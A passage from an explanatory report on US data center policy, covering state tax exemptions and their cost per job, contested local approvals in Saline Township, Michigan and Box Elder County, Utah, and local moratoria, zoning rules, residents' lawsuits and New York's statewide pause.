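| Illinois | Suspend it for two years | Legislators did not act, so the governor stopped processing new agreements on July 1 |
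| Washington | Narrow it | A new law ended the exemption for replacement servers on July 1 |
| Texas | Repeal or limit it | No vote yet; the legislature meets in January 2027 |

Virginia's dispute over its data center tax break held up the state budget for four months. The Senate wanted to repeal the tax break, while Governor Abigail Spanberger and House Democrats said repeal would break a promise to companies and hurt the state's reputation with businesses, according to The Franklin News-Post. Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026) reported that lawmakers passed a compromise on June 22. Senator Louise Lucas, who leads the Senate finance committee, said she would keep pushing for repeal.

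The governors of Ohio and Illinois paused tax breaks for data center projects without an approved agreement. The pauses do little to reduce the cost of existing deals, of which Ohio had 19, including Amazon's. *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Venable, advises those with pending applications to consider whether they can finish before any cutoff.

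Washington's law addresses repeated purchases more directly. Under the same rule, a state would still forgo $420 million on the hypothetical campus's first servers but would collect $420 million each time they were replaced. A company might respond by keeping its servers longer or putting its next set in another state.

In Texas, the effort to end the tax exemption for data centers has support from both parties. Joan Huffman, the Republican who chairs the Senate's finance committee, called the cost "unsustainable" in April. Governor Greg Abbott later proposed ending the exemption, according to The Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group, and several Democratic candidates campaigned on similar plans.

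### How many jobs the incentives buy

Most of the jobs at a data center, such as the thousands at QTS's Fayetteville site, end with construction. Diorio told Bloomberg Tax that a data center may have only 10 or 20 full-time employees once it opens, but that it also gives steady work to local electricians, plumbers and other contractors.

The Texas Tribune examined 53 local tax agreements for 34 data centers in an investigation that KWBU republished as *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in local taxes* (2026). The agreements guaranteed 465 jobs in total, and about half had no job requirement.

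| Agreements | Taxes given up | Jobs | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 local agreements in Texas | About $1 billion | 465 guaranteed | $2.2 million |
| 19 state agreements in Ohio | $549 million, estimated at signing | 496 promised | $1.1 million |
| CloudBurst in Guadalupe County, Texas | $500 million, estimated | 480 expected | $1 million |

These costs per job are rough because companies may hire more people than they guaranteed, and the figures leave out construction workers and contractors. The Ohio tax estimates are also probably too low. In Virginia, operators reported 1,197 net new jobs in fiscal 2024, according to the Commonwealth of Virginia's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The exemption cost $1 billion that year, but it also supported data centers whose jobs already existed.

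Permanent jobs alone can't repay an exemption of this size. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce puts the average technician salary at $85,000, so 100 workers would earn $8.5 million a year. A 5% state income tax on their wages would raise $425,000 a year, about a thousandth of the $420 million the state would give up on the hypothetical campus's first servers.

The few states that have calculated their returns lose 52 to 70 cents of every dollar they spend on the exemptions, according to AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers*. The institute campaigns against data center expansion, and it took the range from Good Jobs First. The host county can still be better off even if the state loses money.

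### Why a county may gain when its state loses

Loudoun County, Virginia, gets 38% of its revenue from data centers. The state exempts their servers from sales tax, but the county taxes the property every year.

If the hypothetical campus were in a county with a 1% tax on business equipment, its $7 billion of servers would bring in $70 million in the first year. If their taxable value then fell by a fifth of the original price each year, the county would collect $210 million over five years, or $63 million with a 70% abatement. Some states don't tax business equipment, so a county there would collect only on the land and buildings.

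The county's revenue also falls from $70 million in the first year to $14 million in the fifth unless the company buys new servers. A county that depends on data centers would have to raise other taxes or cut services if an AI slump delayed those purchases.

Smaller cities have also gained revenue. According to the City of Linn Valley's *What other communities have experienced*, Microsoft is the largest taxpayer in Cheyenne, Wyoming, paying about $11 million a year, and its latest expansion there uses no local property-tax incentives. New Albany, Ohio, collected $10 million in one year from a special charge on its data centers. The money helped pay for a larger police station, a park and a playground.

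Generous abatements can take away much of this benefit. In Oregon, data centers owned by Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta received $616 million in property-tax abatements from 2016 to 2025, according to AutoInformed. Crook County, where Meta and Apple have data centers, waived $29 million for companies in 2024. Meta donated about $2 million to the county's schools over a decade, according to the AI Now Institute.

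### Would the companies have come anyway?

*Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) cites research by Nathan Jensen and by Slattery and Zidar finding that governments have often paid companies for location decisions the companies had already made. Officials keep offering incentives partly because voters reward politicians who attract companies. However, the research covers many kinds of business, and most of them, unlike data centers, don't buy billions of dollars of equipment every few years.

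Dick Lavine, a former analyst at the left-leaning group Every Texan, told the Tribune that land and energy matter much more to data center companies than taxes do. Recent cases support his view. Google dropped its request for an $80 million tax break in Minnesota and still went ahead with a smaller project, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote*. Microsoft has said it will no longer seek property-tax incentives for future data centers, according to an opinion piece in The Gazette.

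The industry replies that taxes on equipment can push a project into another state. Diorio says an exemption can decide between similar sites because it lowers the cost of building. In Springfield, Ohio, a local development official called a 50% exemption a "major factor" in Crusoe Energy Systems' choice of the city over sites in four other states, but his account is weak evidence because he was asking the state to approve the exemption at the time. San Angelo LIVE!'s *The San Angelo Data Center Will Qualify for a Huge Tax Incentive* reports that Paul Morris, who heads a Utah development authority, said no hyperscale company would come if officials tried to tax the equipment as property. Loudoun's revenue makes that hard to accept as a general rule.

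The sales tax is large enough that the industry's argument is worth taking seriously. If the hypothetical campus uses 250 MW around the clock and replaces its servers every five years, a 6% sales tax costs as much as paying 3.8 cents more per kilowatt-hour. A company choosing between two sites with similar access to power would notice that difference.

A state could still gain by ending the exemption. Jensen, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that taxpayers would be better off even if Texas lost half the investment, as long as it taxed the rest in full. Whether he is right depends on what other taxes data centers pay.

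Suppose a state has ten campuses like the hypothetical one, and each would owe $420 million in sales tax on its servers.

- If each also pays $210 million in other taxes, the ten bring in $2.1 billion with the exemption. Without it, five campuses would bring in $3.15 billion, so the state gains even if half leave.
- If each pays $840 million in other taxes, the ten bring in $8.4 billion with the exemption. Without it, five would bring in only $6.3 billion, so losing half would hurt.

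The Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation predicted that repealing the sales tax exemption would reduce data center investment in the state by about a third and total tax revenue by about $500 million. With a one-third drop in investment, revenue would fall only if data centers paid more than twice as much in other taxes as they would owe in sales tax. That is a lot to assume of a business with so few permanent workers, although construction and property taxes add to the total.

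Both sides can be right about whether the exemption affects where companies build. When nearly every competing state offers it, none gains an advantage, and companies choose among them based on power and land. But a state could still lose projects if it were the only one to repeal it. Local abatements are easier to refuse, because a town that already has the power connection a company needs can offer something few other places can.

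## Projects that went ahead without local consent

Some data centers have won approval despite a local vote against them or protests from residents. Saline Township, Michigan, rejected one in September 2025, but the developer sued two days later and won approval in a settlement. In Box Elder County, Utah, elected commissioners approved the Stratos project over residents' protests, and a state agency took over land-use decisions for the site.

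### Saline Township, Michigan: the vote and the lawsuit

Saline Township has 2,277 people and no industrial areas. In July 2025, the developer Related Digital applied to rezone 575 acres of farmland for a data center. The planning commission rejected the application after a hearing, and the township board rejected it 4–1 on September 10. The township's treasurer, Jennifer Zink, said that the project conflicted with the master plan and that emergency services weren't prepared for it (Planet Detroit, 2025).

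Related Digital and the landowners sued for exclusionary zoning, which means unreasonably shutting out a legitimate land use. The *Michigan Zoning Enabling Act* (2006) bars a township from totally prohibiting a land use if there is a "demonstrated need" for it in the township or the surrounding area, unless the use is illegal or the township has no appropriate place for it.

David Landry, an outside lawyer for the township, told residents that the surrounding area could include all of Washtenaw County, according to The Sun Times News. The lack of industrial land also helped the developer, which could argue that the township had left no room for a data center anywhere. The township could have replied that it had refused only one site, or that none of its farmland was suitable. No court ruled on these arguments, because the township settled within weeks.

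### Why the township settled

The township feared a judgment it couldn't pay. The plaintiffs had warned through their lawyer that they might add a claim for damages. The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, mentioned a $50 million judgment against another Michigan township in a zoning dispute, and called such an outcome "rare, but it's not impossible." A judgment that size would come to about $22,000 per resident of Saline Township. The township's insurance covered only $500,000, including legal fees, and Trustee Tom Hammond told The Sun Times News that losing in court would have meant raising taxes.

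Officials also doubted that winning would save the farmland. The owners had already withdrawn it from a state preservation program, and Lucas thought houses could realistically be built there instead. He also said the developer might find a partner, such as a public university, that doesn't have to follow local zoning. The township would then have a data center but no tax revenue from it and no control over the site.

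The board approved a settlement by 4–1 after more than two hours in closed session, according to The Saline Post's *Saline Township Board Approves Consent Agreement to Avoid Lawsuit, Awaits Response*. On October 15, the parties filed it in court as a consent judgment, an agreement that a judge can enforce. The main terms were:

| Issue | Terms |
|---|---|
| Land use | Only a data center and farming, with no expansion |
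| Water | No evaporative cooling that uses a lot of water; the company pays to fix neighbors' wells if its water use dries them up |
| Power | Electricity from the utility DTE, with no power plant on the site |
| Noise | No more than 55 decibels at the property line |
| Payments | $8 million for fire services, $4 million for farmland preservation and $2 million for community projects |
| Closure | The developer restores the land if the data center goes unused for five years |

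The board negotiated the payments up from $9 million to $14 million, which is less than 0.1% of the $16 billion that Related Digital raised to build the campus. Tim Bruneau, a resident, told Planet Detroit that the sum was "probably a joke for them." Lucas called the settlement "the lesser of two evils" and argued that the township would have had none of the settlement's protections if it had lost in court. Both could be right, because the township got limits on water and noise that matter to neighbors but had little power to demand more money.

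Kathryn Haushalter, who owns land nearby, tried to reopen the settlement, alleging that the board had not voted on it in public. A judge refused to let her join the case in February 2026, Planet Detroit reported. The Saline Post reported that the trustees voted after the meeting reopened, which supports the township's position. The discussion of legal risks that led to the vote was private.

### The OpenAI and Oracle campus now

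Related Digital is building the 1.4-gigawatt campus, called The Barn, for Oracle, which will supply computing power to OpenAI. Construction was underway by April 2026, according to Bank of America (2026), and the companies held a ceremonial groundbreaking on June 1. They expect to finish at the end of 2027 and start operations in early 2028, Bridge Michigan reported.

OpenAI's *Building the infrastructure for the Intelligence Age in Michigan* (2026) credited the project's progress to working "in partnership with the community." Oracle (2026) says the companies have offered the community more than the settlement requires, including $10 million to expand a recreation center. But the township approved the project under legal pressure. WEMU's *Saline Township approves consent agreement for rejected data center* (2025) reported that Lucas had said nobody should take the board's vote as support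 for the project.

The settlement also required the township to grant a 12-year, 50% tax abatement. In July 2026 Oracle asked for one based on a new project value of $43 billion, but the board used the $4.8 billion value from the time of the settlement. That reduced the tax break to less than $20 million a year, according to Gardner. Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) reported that the board also added a clause that lets governments demand repayment if the company breaks its promises.

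The remaining legal fight is mostly about electricity. Michigan's utility commission approved DTE's two power contracts for the campus without a contested case, a trial-like proceeding in which outside parties can examine the evidence. Attorney General Dana Nessel is challenging that decision in the Michigan Court of Appeals, according to her office's *AG Nessel Briefs Appeal Over MPSC Approval* (2026). Environmental groups have also appealed. In August, Davidson (2026) reported their claim that the process exposed customers to nearly $500 million in upfront costs without a public review. Oracle says it will pay its own electricity costs and use a closed-loop cooling system that needs to be filled with water only once, according to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026).

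### Stratos: a state agency and a county vote

The Stratos project in Utah is several times larger. Its developer is O'Leary Digital, led by the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary, and its public partner is the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state agency that promotes economic development with a military connection.

Deseret News (2026) reported that in April 2026, MIDA's documents described a project area of 40,000 acres of private land and 1,200 acres of military and state land. The documents listed a capacity of up to 7.5 gigawatts, while many news reports gave 9. Tom's Hardware's *New AI data center in Utah* puts the state's average electricity use at about 4 gigawatts.

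O'Leary Digital plans to power the campus with natural gas, off the grid. At the emission rate of the 500 MW plant in the earlier example, 7.5 gigawatts of gas plants running all year would release about 3,300 tons of nitrogen oxides.

In early May, Box Elder County's three commissioners unanimously approved an agreement with MIDA and a resolution consenting to the project area. The crowd at the meeting shouted "It's our land!", as heard in WNYC's *The small Utah county fighting a massive data center*. The county said in a press release quoted by Salon that MIDA projects "do not go through the standard local land use approval processes."

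Officials disagree about how much choice the county had. Dan Hemmert, who heads MIDA, told legislators in October that the commissioners "could have voted no, and the project area would not exist," according to KSL's *Lawmakers question head of MIDA over controversial Box Elder County data center*. Commissioner Lee Perry said they had limited power to block the plans because the county had no rules for data centers and had never zoned much of its land.

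The two accounts are compatible, because a no vote would have kept MIDA out, but O'Leary Digital might still have been able to build on unzoned land without MIDA. The commissioners argued that cooperating would at least give them some control. Box Elder consented through its elected officials, but many residents did not think those officials spoke for them.

### The protests and the smaller project area

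Opponents protested at the State Capitol in Salt Lake City on May 14 and May 23. Their main concern was water, especially for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Many residents paid a $15 fee to object to the transfer of 1,900 acre-feet of water from a ranch, according to Ars Technica's *We pissed off a lot of people* (2026).

By December, environmental groups had challenged the project's water application, and the project's estimated use was about 1,000 acre-feet a year, or about 890,000 gallons a day. That is enough to cool only about 95 MW by evaporation, so a campus of several gigawatts would have to rely almost entirely on dry cooling. The project could still affect a lake that is already short of water.

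O'Leary defended the project as a chance for Utah to compete for AI investment, pointing to its land and an existing gas pipeline. Hemmert made the state's security argument, saying federal military leaders had asked for help with computing and energy that did not depend on the grid. But the developer had not announced a major tenant, according to Data Center Frontier's *Utah’s Wonder Valley and the Industrialization of AI Infrastructure*, so it was unclear how much of the campus the military would use.

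In an NBC interview, O'Leary accused one of his critics, the skier and environmentalist Caroline Gleich, of taking money from foreign interests. Gleich, who had run for the US Senate, told Salon that no foreign organization had ever paid for her activism.

On June 4, the developers agreed to halve the project area to 20,000 acres, with the data center likely to cover about 10,000. The protests clearly had an effect, but the concession may be smaller than it sounds, because the Utah Governor's Office's *FAQ on Stratos Project* had already said that most of the original 40,000 acres would remain undeveloped. News reports in October and December still gave a capacity of 7.5 to 9 gigawatts, so there is no sign that the developers also halved the power plants.

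### What has happened in Utah since June

Martin (2026) reported in *Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights* that the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and five anonymous residents sued the officials who had approved Stratos. Another lawsuit challenges the validity of MIDA's board. Residents also tried to put the project to a vote in November, and appealed when the county attorney ruled against them. O'Leary Digital joined that case to defend its interests. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reported that MIDA said in July its own work was "paused" because it had no action to take, but that O'Leary's team continued to work on the design.

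Governor Spencer Cox praised the Box Elder data center in the spring as "forward-thinking" (Utah Business, 2026). In August he called the approval process "not good" and asked for his office to have a bigger role in such decisions (*Box Elder data center process was ‘not good,’ Gov. Cox says*, The Salt Lake Tribune, 2026).

On December 2, the county commissioners banned from unincorporated areas any data center that needs at least 10 MW of power or 10 acre-feet of water a year. They also zoned all previously unzoned land. Stratos is exempt and can still go ahead, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*. Perry said future developers would no longer be able to "circumvent the system." That should hold for ordinary private projects, but MIDA projects don't go through the usual county approvals, so the county's best protection against another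 one may still be to refuse consent.

### Secrecy before the hearing

Much of the anger in Box Elder was about timing. According to Carlisle (2026), in *County commissioners had two meetings about Stratos data center*, a MIDA employee emailed the commissioners on March 26, and they met twice about Stratos before the public heard of it. Hemmert told legislators that MIDA posts its meetings on its own website and the state's. Representative James Dunnigan replied that this was "not adequate notice," since few people check those sites.

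Besides nondisclosure agreements, developers keep projects quiet by using code names and shell companies that sign contracts for unnamed clients. DTE's contracts for the Saline campus are with Green Chile Ventures LLC, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General’s Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026). Google's one-gigawatt project in Van Buren Township, Michigan, was apparently called Project Cannoli. State regulators approved its power contracts in October, according to Allnutt's *Michigan regulators OK DTE contracts for Google data center* (2026).

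Companies keep projects secret partly because of concerns about competitors and securities law, and partly because a landowner who knows the buyer is Google or Meta can ask for a higher price. These are better reasons to withhold a company's name than to withhold a project's size, power demand or water use, which residents need to know to judge the project.

Each private deal made before the public hearing makes a project harder to refuse. Miklian explains that land purchases and contracts commit a developer to a site, often before residents hear about it. Officials who have helped arrange power and tax breaks then have a reason to defend their work. By the time of the hearing, the discussion may be about the terms of the project, with little chance of stopping it.

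Secrecy does not explain every case. Saline Township held a hearing and voted no before committing to anything. Lucas said the township had never sought a data center and that the proposal "just suddenly came" to it. More openness would not have protected the township from the lawsuit.

### When the state takes over the decision

Preemption means that state law takes a decision away from local government. Stratos is a partial example from 2026, because the county had to consent before MIDA's process could replace the county's land-use approval.

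Michigan's exclusionary zoning law limits local control less. Townships still write their own zoning rules, but a court can overturn one that totally excludes a land use. The threat of a lawsuit was enough to change Saline Township's decision, partly because it was too small to risk losing.

States can also overrule towns that want data centers. New York's pause on permits applies even if the host town welcomes the project. Data center opponents who reject state control in Utah may therefore support it elsewhere, and developers may too.

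### Should residents have a veto?

The case for a local veto is that neighbors bear the noise, traffic and exhaust, while most of the people who use a data center live somewhere else. Unlike a landowner, who can decline to sell, the neighbors have no way to refuse. A veto would also give a town more bargaining power. Saline Township negotiated under the threat of a ruinous judgment, and it might have gotten much more than $14 million if it had been free to reject the project.

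The main argument against a local veto is that each town could leave the burden to another. Homeowners with time to attend hearings already have outsized influence on land use, as Miklian points out, so a rejected project may end up where residents are less able to object. If every town refused, a region could also lose something it needs. Laws against exclusionary zoning guard against that.

How well this argument fits data centers depends on whether a region needs them nearby. Unlike a landfill or a hospital, a campus that trains AI models doesn't have to be fairly close to the people it serves, and Miklian notes that data centers can move more easily than most large projects. When one town refuses a data center, its region therefore loses little beyond taxes and jobs. But the loss grows as more towns refuse, and some computing needs to be near its users.

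A town's veto can keep noise and exhaust away from its homes, but state or regional rules are better suited to managing wholesale electricity prices and shared water sources.

These projects also raise the question of who should be able to veto them. In Saline Township, some of the plaintiffs were local landowners who wanted the project. In Utah, people across the state worried about the Great Salt Lake, but only Box Elder County's three commissioners could refuse consent, and they granted it. Two of them, Perry and Boyd Bingham, lost their primaries in June, partly because of Stratos, but their defeat did not undo the approval.

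## Moratoria, zoning bans and lawsuits

A local government can pause data center applications with a moratorium, or change its zoning to restrict or ban data centers. Residents can sue if officials approve a project anyway. A pause or a new zoning rule rarely stops a project that already has its permits. A lawsuit can, but residents who win usually do so by showing that there were mistakes in procedure, not that the data center is a bad idea.

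### How a moratorium works

Officials usually say a moratorium gives them time to write rules. In North Carolina, where dozens of local governments passed moratoria in six months, officials said their planning ordinances weren't equipped for modern data centers (Thomae, 2026, *Data centers face moratorium fever from NC local governments*). A short pause tied to real planning work is easier to defend in court than an open-ended one that amounts to a ban.

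Moratoria vary widely in length. The City of Cleveland's *Cleveland City Council Approves Temporary Pause on New Standalone Data Centers* (2026) describes a three-month pause that the council could extend by another three months. Charlotte, North Carolina, chose 150 days, and Lochbuie, Colorado, chose five years.

Most pauses also have a size threshold, which exempts the server rooms of ordinary businesses. A developer can avoid the pause by proposing a site just below the threshold. If the threshold is 20 MW, a 19 MW data center could go ahead, although it would use as much electricity as about 15,000 homes. An ordinance written for the City of Savannah, Georgia, sets the threshold at 10 MW. It also bars owners from converting warehouses of 200,000 square feet or more into data centers, the kind of conversion Hexa wanted to do in Monroe Township.

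The biggest gap in most moratoria comes from vested rights, which let a developer proceed under the rules in force when it applied or received its permit. Some states grant the right once the developer files a complete application, while others require it to have a permit and to have spent substantial money relying on it. The project that alarmed residents is often the furthest along, so it is the most likely to be exempt from the moratorium.

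Two planned data centers in east Charlotte set off the campaign for a moratorium, and opponents went door to door near one that was already under construction. The moratorium passed unanimously on June 8, but projects approved before that date could continue, according to the City of Charlotte's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

Some local governments may not have the power to pass a moratorium. Officials in Hood County, Texas, rejected a six-month pause after a state senator urged the attorney general to intervene, Mural reported. West Virginia passed a law in 2025 that reduces local zoning powers over data centers. New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill in May 2026.

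A moratorium can also expire before the new rules are ready. Miklian's inventory lists 603 local moratoria and other restrictions. By October 2026, local governments had extended 46 of them and replaced 30, and another 19 had expired.

### Birmingham, Alabama: 180 days and two exemptions

Birmingham's zoning code classified data centers as a type of office, so the city had no rules on their noise, power or water use. Staff proposed a pause at a hearing on January 13, 2026. They called it a "suspension" to signal that the city was still open to development, according to Bloomberg Government's *Birmingham Vote on Data Center Pause Highlights Search for Rules*.

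On March 3 the council voted unanimously to stop taking applications for new or expanding hyperscale data centers for 180 days. The pause did not apply to sites under 20 MW, Bowser reported in The Birmingham Times. Developers could have filed applications in the seven weeks between the January hearing and the vote, but there is no report that any did.

The council exempted two projects because they were already in permitting: an expansion by the data center company DC BLOX, and a 300 MW data center planned by Nebius, an AI cloud company, in the Oxmoor Valley area. Many residents who spoke for the pause were worried about Nebius in particular.

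Opponents had one other chance to stop Nebius, because the company planned to build a switching station and a substation to distribute power on the site. The city's zoning board spent months considering them and cast conflicting votes. WBHM (2026) reported that city officials then concluded that neither facility met the code's definition of a "utility substation", so Nebius didn't need the city's approval for them.

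Independence, Missouri, also paused new applications for data centers and battery storage but exempted a Nebius project already under review, according to Miklian.

Birmingham's pause did produce rules for future projects. The council planned to vote on April 28 but delayed the vote until June to revise the draft and give new public notice, according to *Alabama Moratoria* (2026), an online inventory. The council then passed the ordinance 6–3, although most residents who spoke wanted stronger protections, Alabama Political Reporter (2026) reported.

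WBHM's *Data Center Dilemma* (2026) counts 20 requirements for hyperscale sites, which the ordinance defines as those above 200,000 square feet or 30 MW. The main ones are:

- **Distance:** at least 500 feet from residential areas and 1,000 feet from major transit stations, on a lot of five acres or more
- **Noise:** one study before construction and another afterward
- **Water:** closed-loop cooling, with figures for expected use and proof that the water and sewer systems have capacity
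- **Power:** gas and diesel generators only for outages, emergencies, testing and maintenance
- **Changes:** a possible new review if the owner increases the building's size, power demand or water use beyond what the city approved

The water rule may be weaker than it looks, because some closed-loop systems still evaporate water. The power rule is stricter, since it blocks the on-site gas plants that some developers use to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

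The council also dropped a requirement, which residents wanted, that each hyperscale site get a special exception after a public hearing before a board. Under the final version, a project that meets the conditions and needs no special exception can go through ordinary permitting, which may not include a hearing, though neighbors within 500 feet get a letter.

### Refusals, bans and conditions

Under its zoning powers, a council can refuse to rezone a particular site, remove data centers from the list of permitted uses, or allow them with conditions.

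Refusing to rezone land is usually the easiest decision to defend in court, because the developer is asking the council to change the law, and courts generally give elected officials wide discretion over that. But a council has this option only if the project needs rezoning, and the developer can still sue. Developers sued both Chatham County, North Carolina, and Saline Township over zoning decisions, and Saline Township settled.

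When a town removes data centers from its permitted uses, future applicants can no longer build them by right. The owner of a data center that is already running can generally keep operating it as a "nonconforming use", though the town may be able to limit its expansion.

A total ban is easier to challenge in states that require local zoning to allow every legitimate land use somewhere. Michigan has a law against exclusionary zoning, and Pennsylvania courts apply a similar rule. In Alabama, a Birmingham official said the city could not ban a legal land use outright, according to Alabama Political Reporter.

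The difference is largely in what a developer has to prove. If a town bans data centers, the developer can prove the exclusion from the wording of the ordinance, and the town has to justify it. If the town sets conditions, the developer has to show that they are unreasonable or impossible to meet. The town can defend a noise limit with a sound study and a water limit with its utility's capacity figures.

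Strict enough conditions can still amount to a ban. Suppose a developer owns a square 160-acre site, half a mile on each side, with homes along every edge.

- A 500-foot buffer leaves about 62 acres for building.
- A 1,000-foot buffer leaves about 9 acres.
- A buffer of a quarter mile (1,320 feet) leaves nothing.

If a town's buffer ruled out every site in town, a developer could argue that the town had effectively banned data centers. A council can defend its buffer more easily if it bases the distances on noise measurements and checks on a map that some land still qualifies.

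Supporters of data centers also object to rules that single out one industry. Ohio's utility regulator rejected a version of that argument about electricity charges, but zoning law is separate and varies by state. Courts haven't fully tested New Jersey's many bans, since Hexa's case against Monroe Township was still open in November.

### A residents' lawsuit that ended a project

Judges rarely decide whether a data center is a good use of land, so residents look for a step that officials skipped, such as a public notice or an open meeting. If they find one, a court can cancel the approval even after the developer has worked on the project for years.

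In December 2023 the county board in Prince William County, Virginia, approved three rezonings for the Digital Gateway, a development of as many as 37 data centers on 1,760 acres of mostly rural land near Manassas National Battlefield Park. Before the hearing, Virginia law required two newspaper ads, at least six days apart, stating where the public could examine the proposed ordinances. The county's own rules required at least five days between the second ad and the hearing.

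The county planned to run the ads in The Washington Post on November 28 and December 5, before the hearing on December 12. The newspaper emailed the board's clerk that she had to confirm the $7,509 order by the next afternoon. She didn't, and the first ad never ran. The county then bought replacement ads, but each had a problem.

| Ad | Could the public examine the ordinances? | Timing |
|---|---|---|
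| December 2 | No, not until December 7 | Ten days before the hearing |
| December 5 | No | Only three days after the first ad |
| December 9 | Yes | Only three days before the hearing |

One supervisor moved to postpone the hearing until the county had given proper notice, but the motion failed 5–3. The meeting lasted 27 hours, including more than 17 hours of public comment. The board then approved the largest rezoning and the two beside it 4–3, with one abstention.

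Two groups of landowners sued within the 30 days that state law allows. One trial judge blamed the newspaper for the missing ad and dismissed the first case. Another judge heard five days of evidence in the second case, blamed the county and canceled all three rezonings in August 2025.

On March 31, 2026, the Virginia Court of Appeals agreed with the second judge. *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County v. Oak Valley Homeowners* (Raphael, 2026) held that the rezonings were void from the start. The county and the developers had argued that the landowners knew about the hearing, and three of them had spoken at it. Judge Raphael answered that the law excuses a missing letter to a neighbor who already knows about a hearing, but not a defective notice to the public.

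Most of the same residents had lost an earlier case against the county's plan for the area. In 2025, the court rejected their claim that the board had a duty to listen to and consider what people said at the hearing. Residents could still enforce the rules on when an ad ran.

A county can usually correct a notice error by advertising again and holding another vote, but Prince William didn't. InsideNoVa reported in *Prince William Co. withdraws from Digital Gateway lawsuit, reversing course from 2023* (2026) that the board voted unanimously in April to leave the case after spending $1.72 million on legal challenges. Compass, one of the two developers, also dropped out. The other, QTS, withdrew the last appeal on July 2 and ended the project, according to Potomac Local (2026). QTS still planned to invest $5 billion elsewhere in the state, Reuters reported in *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital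 Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026).

The ruling canceled the project's approval, but it ended the project only because the board no longer wanted to defend that approval. The county's politics had time to change during the delay of more than two years.

Virginia's notice rules apply to any zoning ordinance, so a developer could also get a data center ban overturned if the local government failed to advertise it.

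### Open meetings and environmental review

An open-meetings case can be cheaper to bring. In August 2026, eight residents without a lawyer won one against the planning commission in Salem Township, Pennsylvania. They said the commission had locked some people out of a meeting on zoning for the township's third data center site. A Luzerne County judge ruled that the commission had violated the state's Sunshine Act (Turner, 2026, *Residents win Sunshine Act case in data center hotbed*).

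The ruling voided the meeting, so the township scheduled another, which the residents said the judge refused to block. Unlike the supervisors in Prince William, these officials still wanted to go ahead and only needed to hold the meeting again.

Residents can also sue over environmental review. Some states, including New York, require an agency to study a project's environmental effects before it makes certain decisions. Residents can argue that the agency skipped the study or left out something important, such as the water supply. If they win, the agency usually has to do or redo the study and can then approve the same project. These laws generally apply to decisions in which officials have a choice, so a data center that needs only a routine building permit may not need a review.

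In any of these cases, residents must first show that the project would harm them in particular. In the earlier Virginia case, the court found that plaintiffs could sue because they lived within 2,000 feet of the planned area and described specific harms. An opponent who lives across the county may have no right to sue.

### Air permits, water, records and power contracts

Opponents can also challenge one of the other approvals or services a data center needs.

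In Lowell, Massachusetts, residents sued over state air permits for a 352,000-square-foot data center in a dense neighborhood. On August 10, 2026, a judge barred its owner, the Markley Group, from installing four new diesel generators while the case continues, according to GBH's *Court orders pause Lowell data center expansion* (2026). The order pauses the expansion but doesn't shut down the existing data center.

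**Water and annexation.** In Michigan, the Ypsilanti utility's yearlong halt on new service also blocks water for a data center that the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory are developing, Mural reported. A public university may not have to follow local zoning, so withholding water can hinder a project that a township has no power to refuse. But some utilities have a duty to serve, and a developer may find another source, as Project Blue did after Tucson refused it annexation and water.

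A public records request can uncover contracts and water figures in time for a hearing, though it can't stop a project. Requesters have little control over the timing, as the 13-month fight over Google's water records in The Dalles showed.

**Utility commissions.** A town or residents' group can ask to intervene in a case about a data center's power contract. If the commission agrees, the group can usually request documents, question witnesses and appeal. It can contest who pays for power lines, but not whether the land is suitable. Intervention is possible only if the commission holds a full case, which Michigan's did not do for the Saline campus.

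### New York's statewide pause

New York was the first state to impose a moratorium on large data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul had rejected the idea in May, saying she didn't want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry. She changed her mind by July and later made the pause central to her reelection campaign, according to *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (Campbell, 2026). Hochul said the state had 30 pending applications and that their scale had helped persuade her.

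Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 on July 14, 2026. It stops New York's environmental department from issuing discretionary permits for data centers that can use 50 MW or more. The pause lasts until another agency finishes a statewide study of data centers' effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul has said that will take about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

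The order has exemptions like those in local moratoria. It covers only incomplete applications, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. It also exempts data centers that mainly serve manufacturing, medical care or education.

State legislators had passed their own bill on June 4, with a one-year pause on data centers of 20 MW or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). A 40 MW site could seek permits under the governor's order but not under the bill. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* that the bill had not yet reached Hochul in early December and that supporters held a rally to urge her to sign it.

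Governors and legislators elsewhere were hesitant to follow, according to *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026). One reason is fear of losing investment, which Hochul herself cited in May. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause partly to save a single project. Pennsylvania and Texas turned to conditions and disclosure instead.

A pause would also do less for household bills in many other states than in New York. New York's grid operator serves only New York, so the state keeps much of the benefit of lower demand. If a state in PJM acted alone, its households would still pay capacity prices pushed up by data centers in neighboring states.

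Local governments moved faster. By August, at least one city or county in most states had acted to pause data centers. Aton said the resulting mix of rules was harder for companies to handle because they have to lobby hundreds of councils instead of one legislature.

### What a council can do during a pause

A pause is useful only if the council has better rules when it ends. Birmingham expected to need eight weeks after its vote to finish them but took about three months, even though staff had already begun drafting. A three-month pause like Cleveland's would have left Birmingham almost no spare time.

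Councils can draw on the 17 guides that Jackson and Bernard collected, which include model zoning ordinances for Kentucky and Pennsylvania, a Georgia Tech collection of local ordinances and a Columbia University database of community benefit agreements. Some of the guides come from groups that campaign against data centers, so a council should check a model ordinance's limits against its own state's law before copying them.

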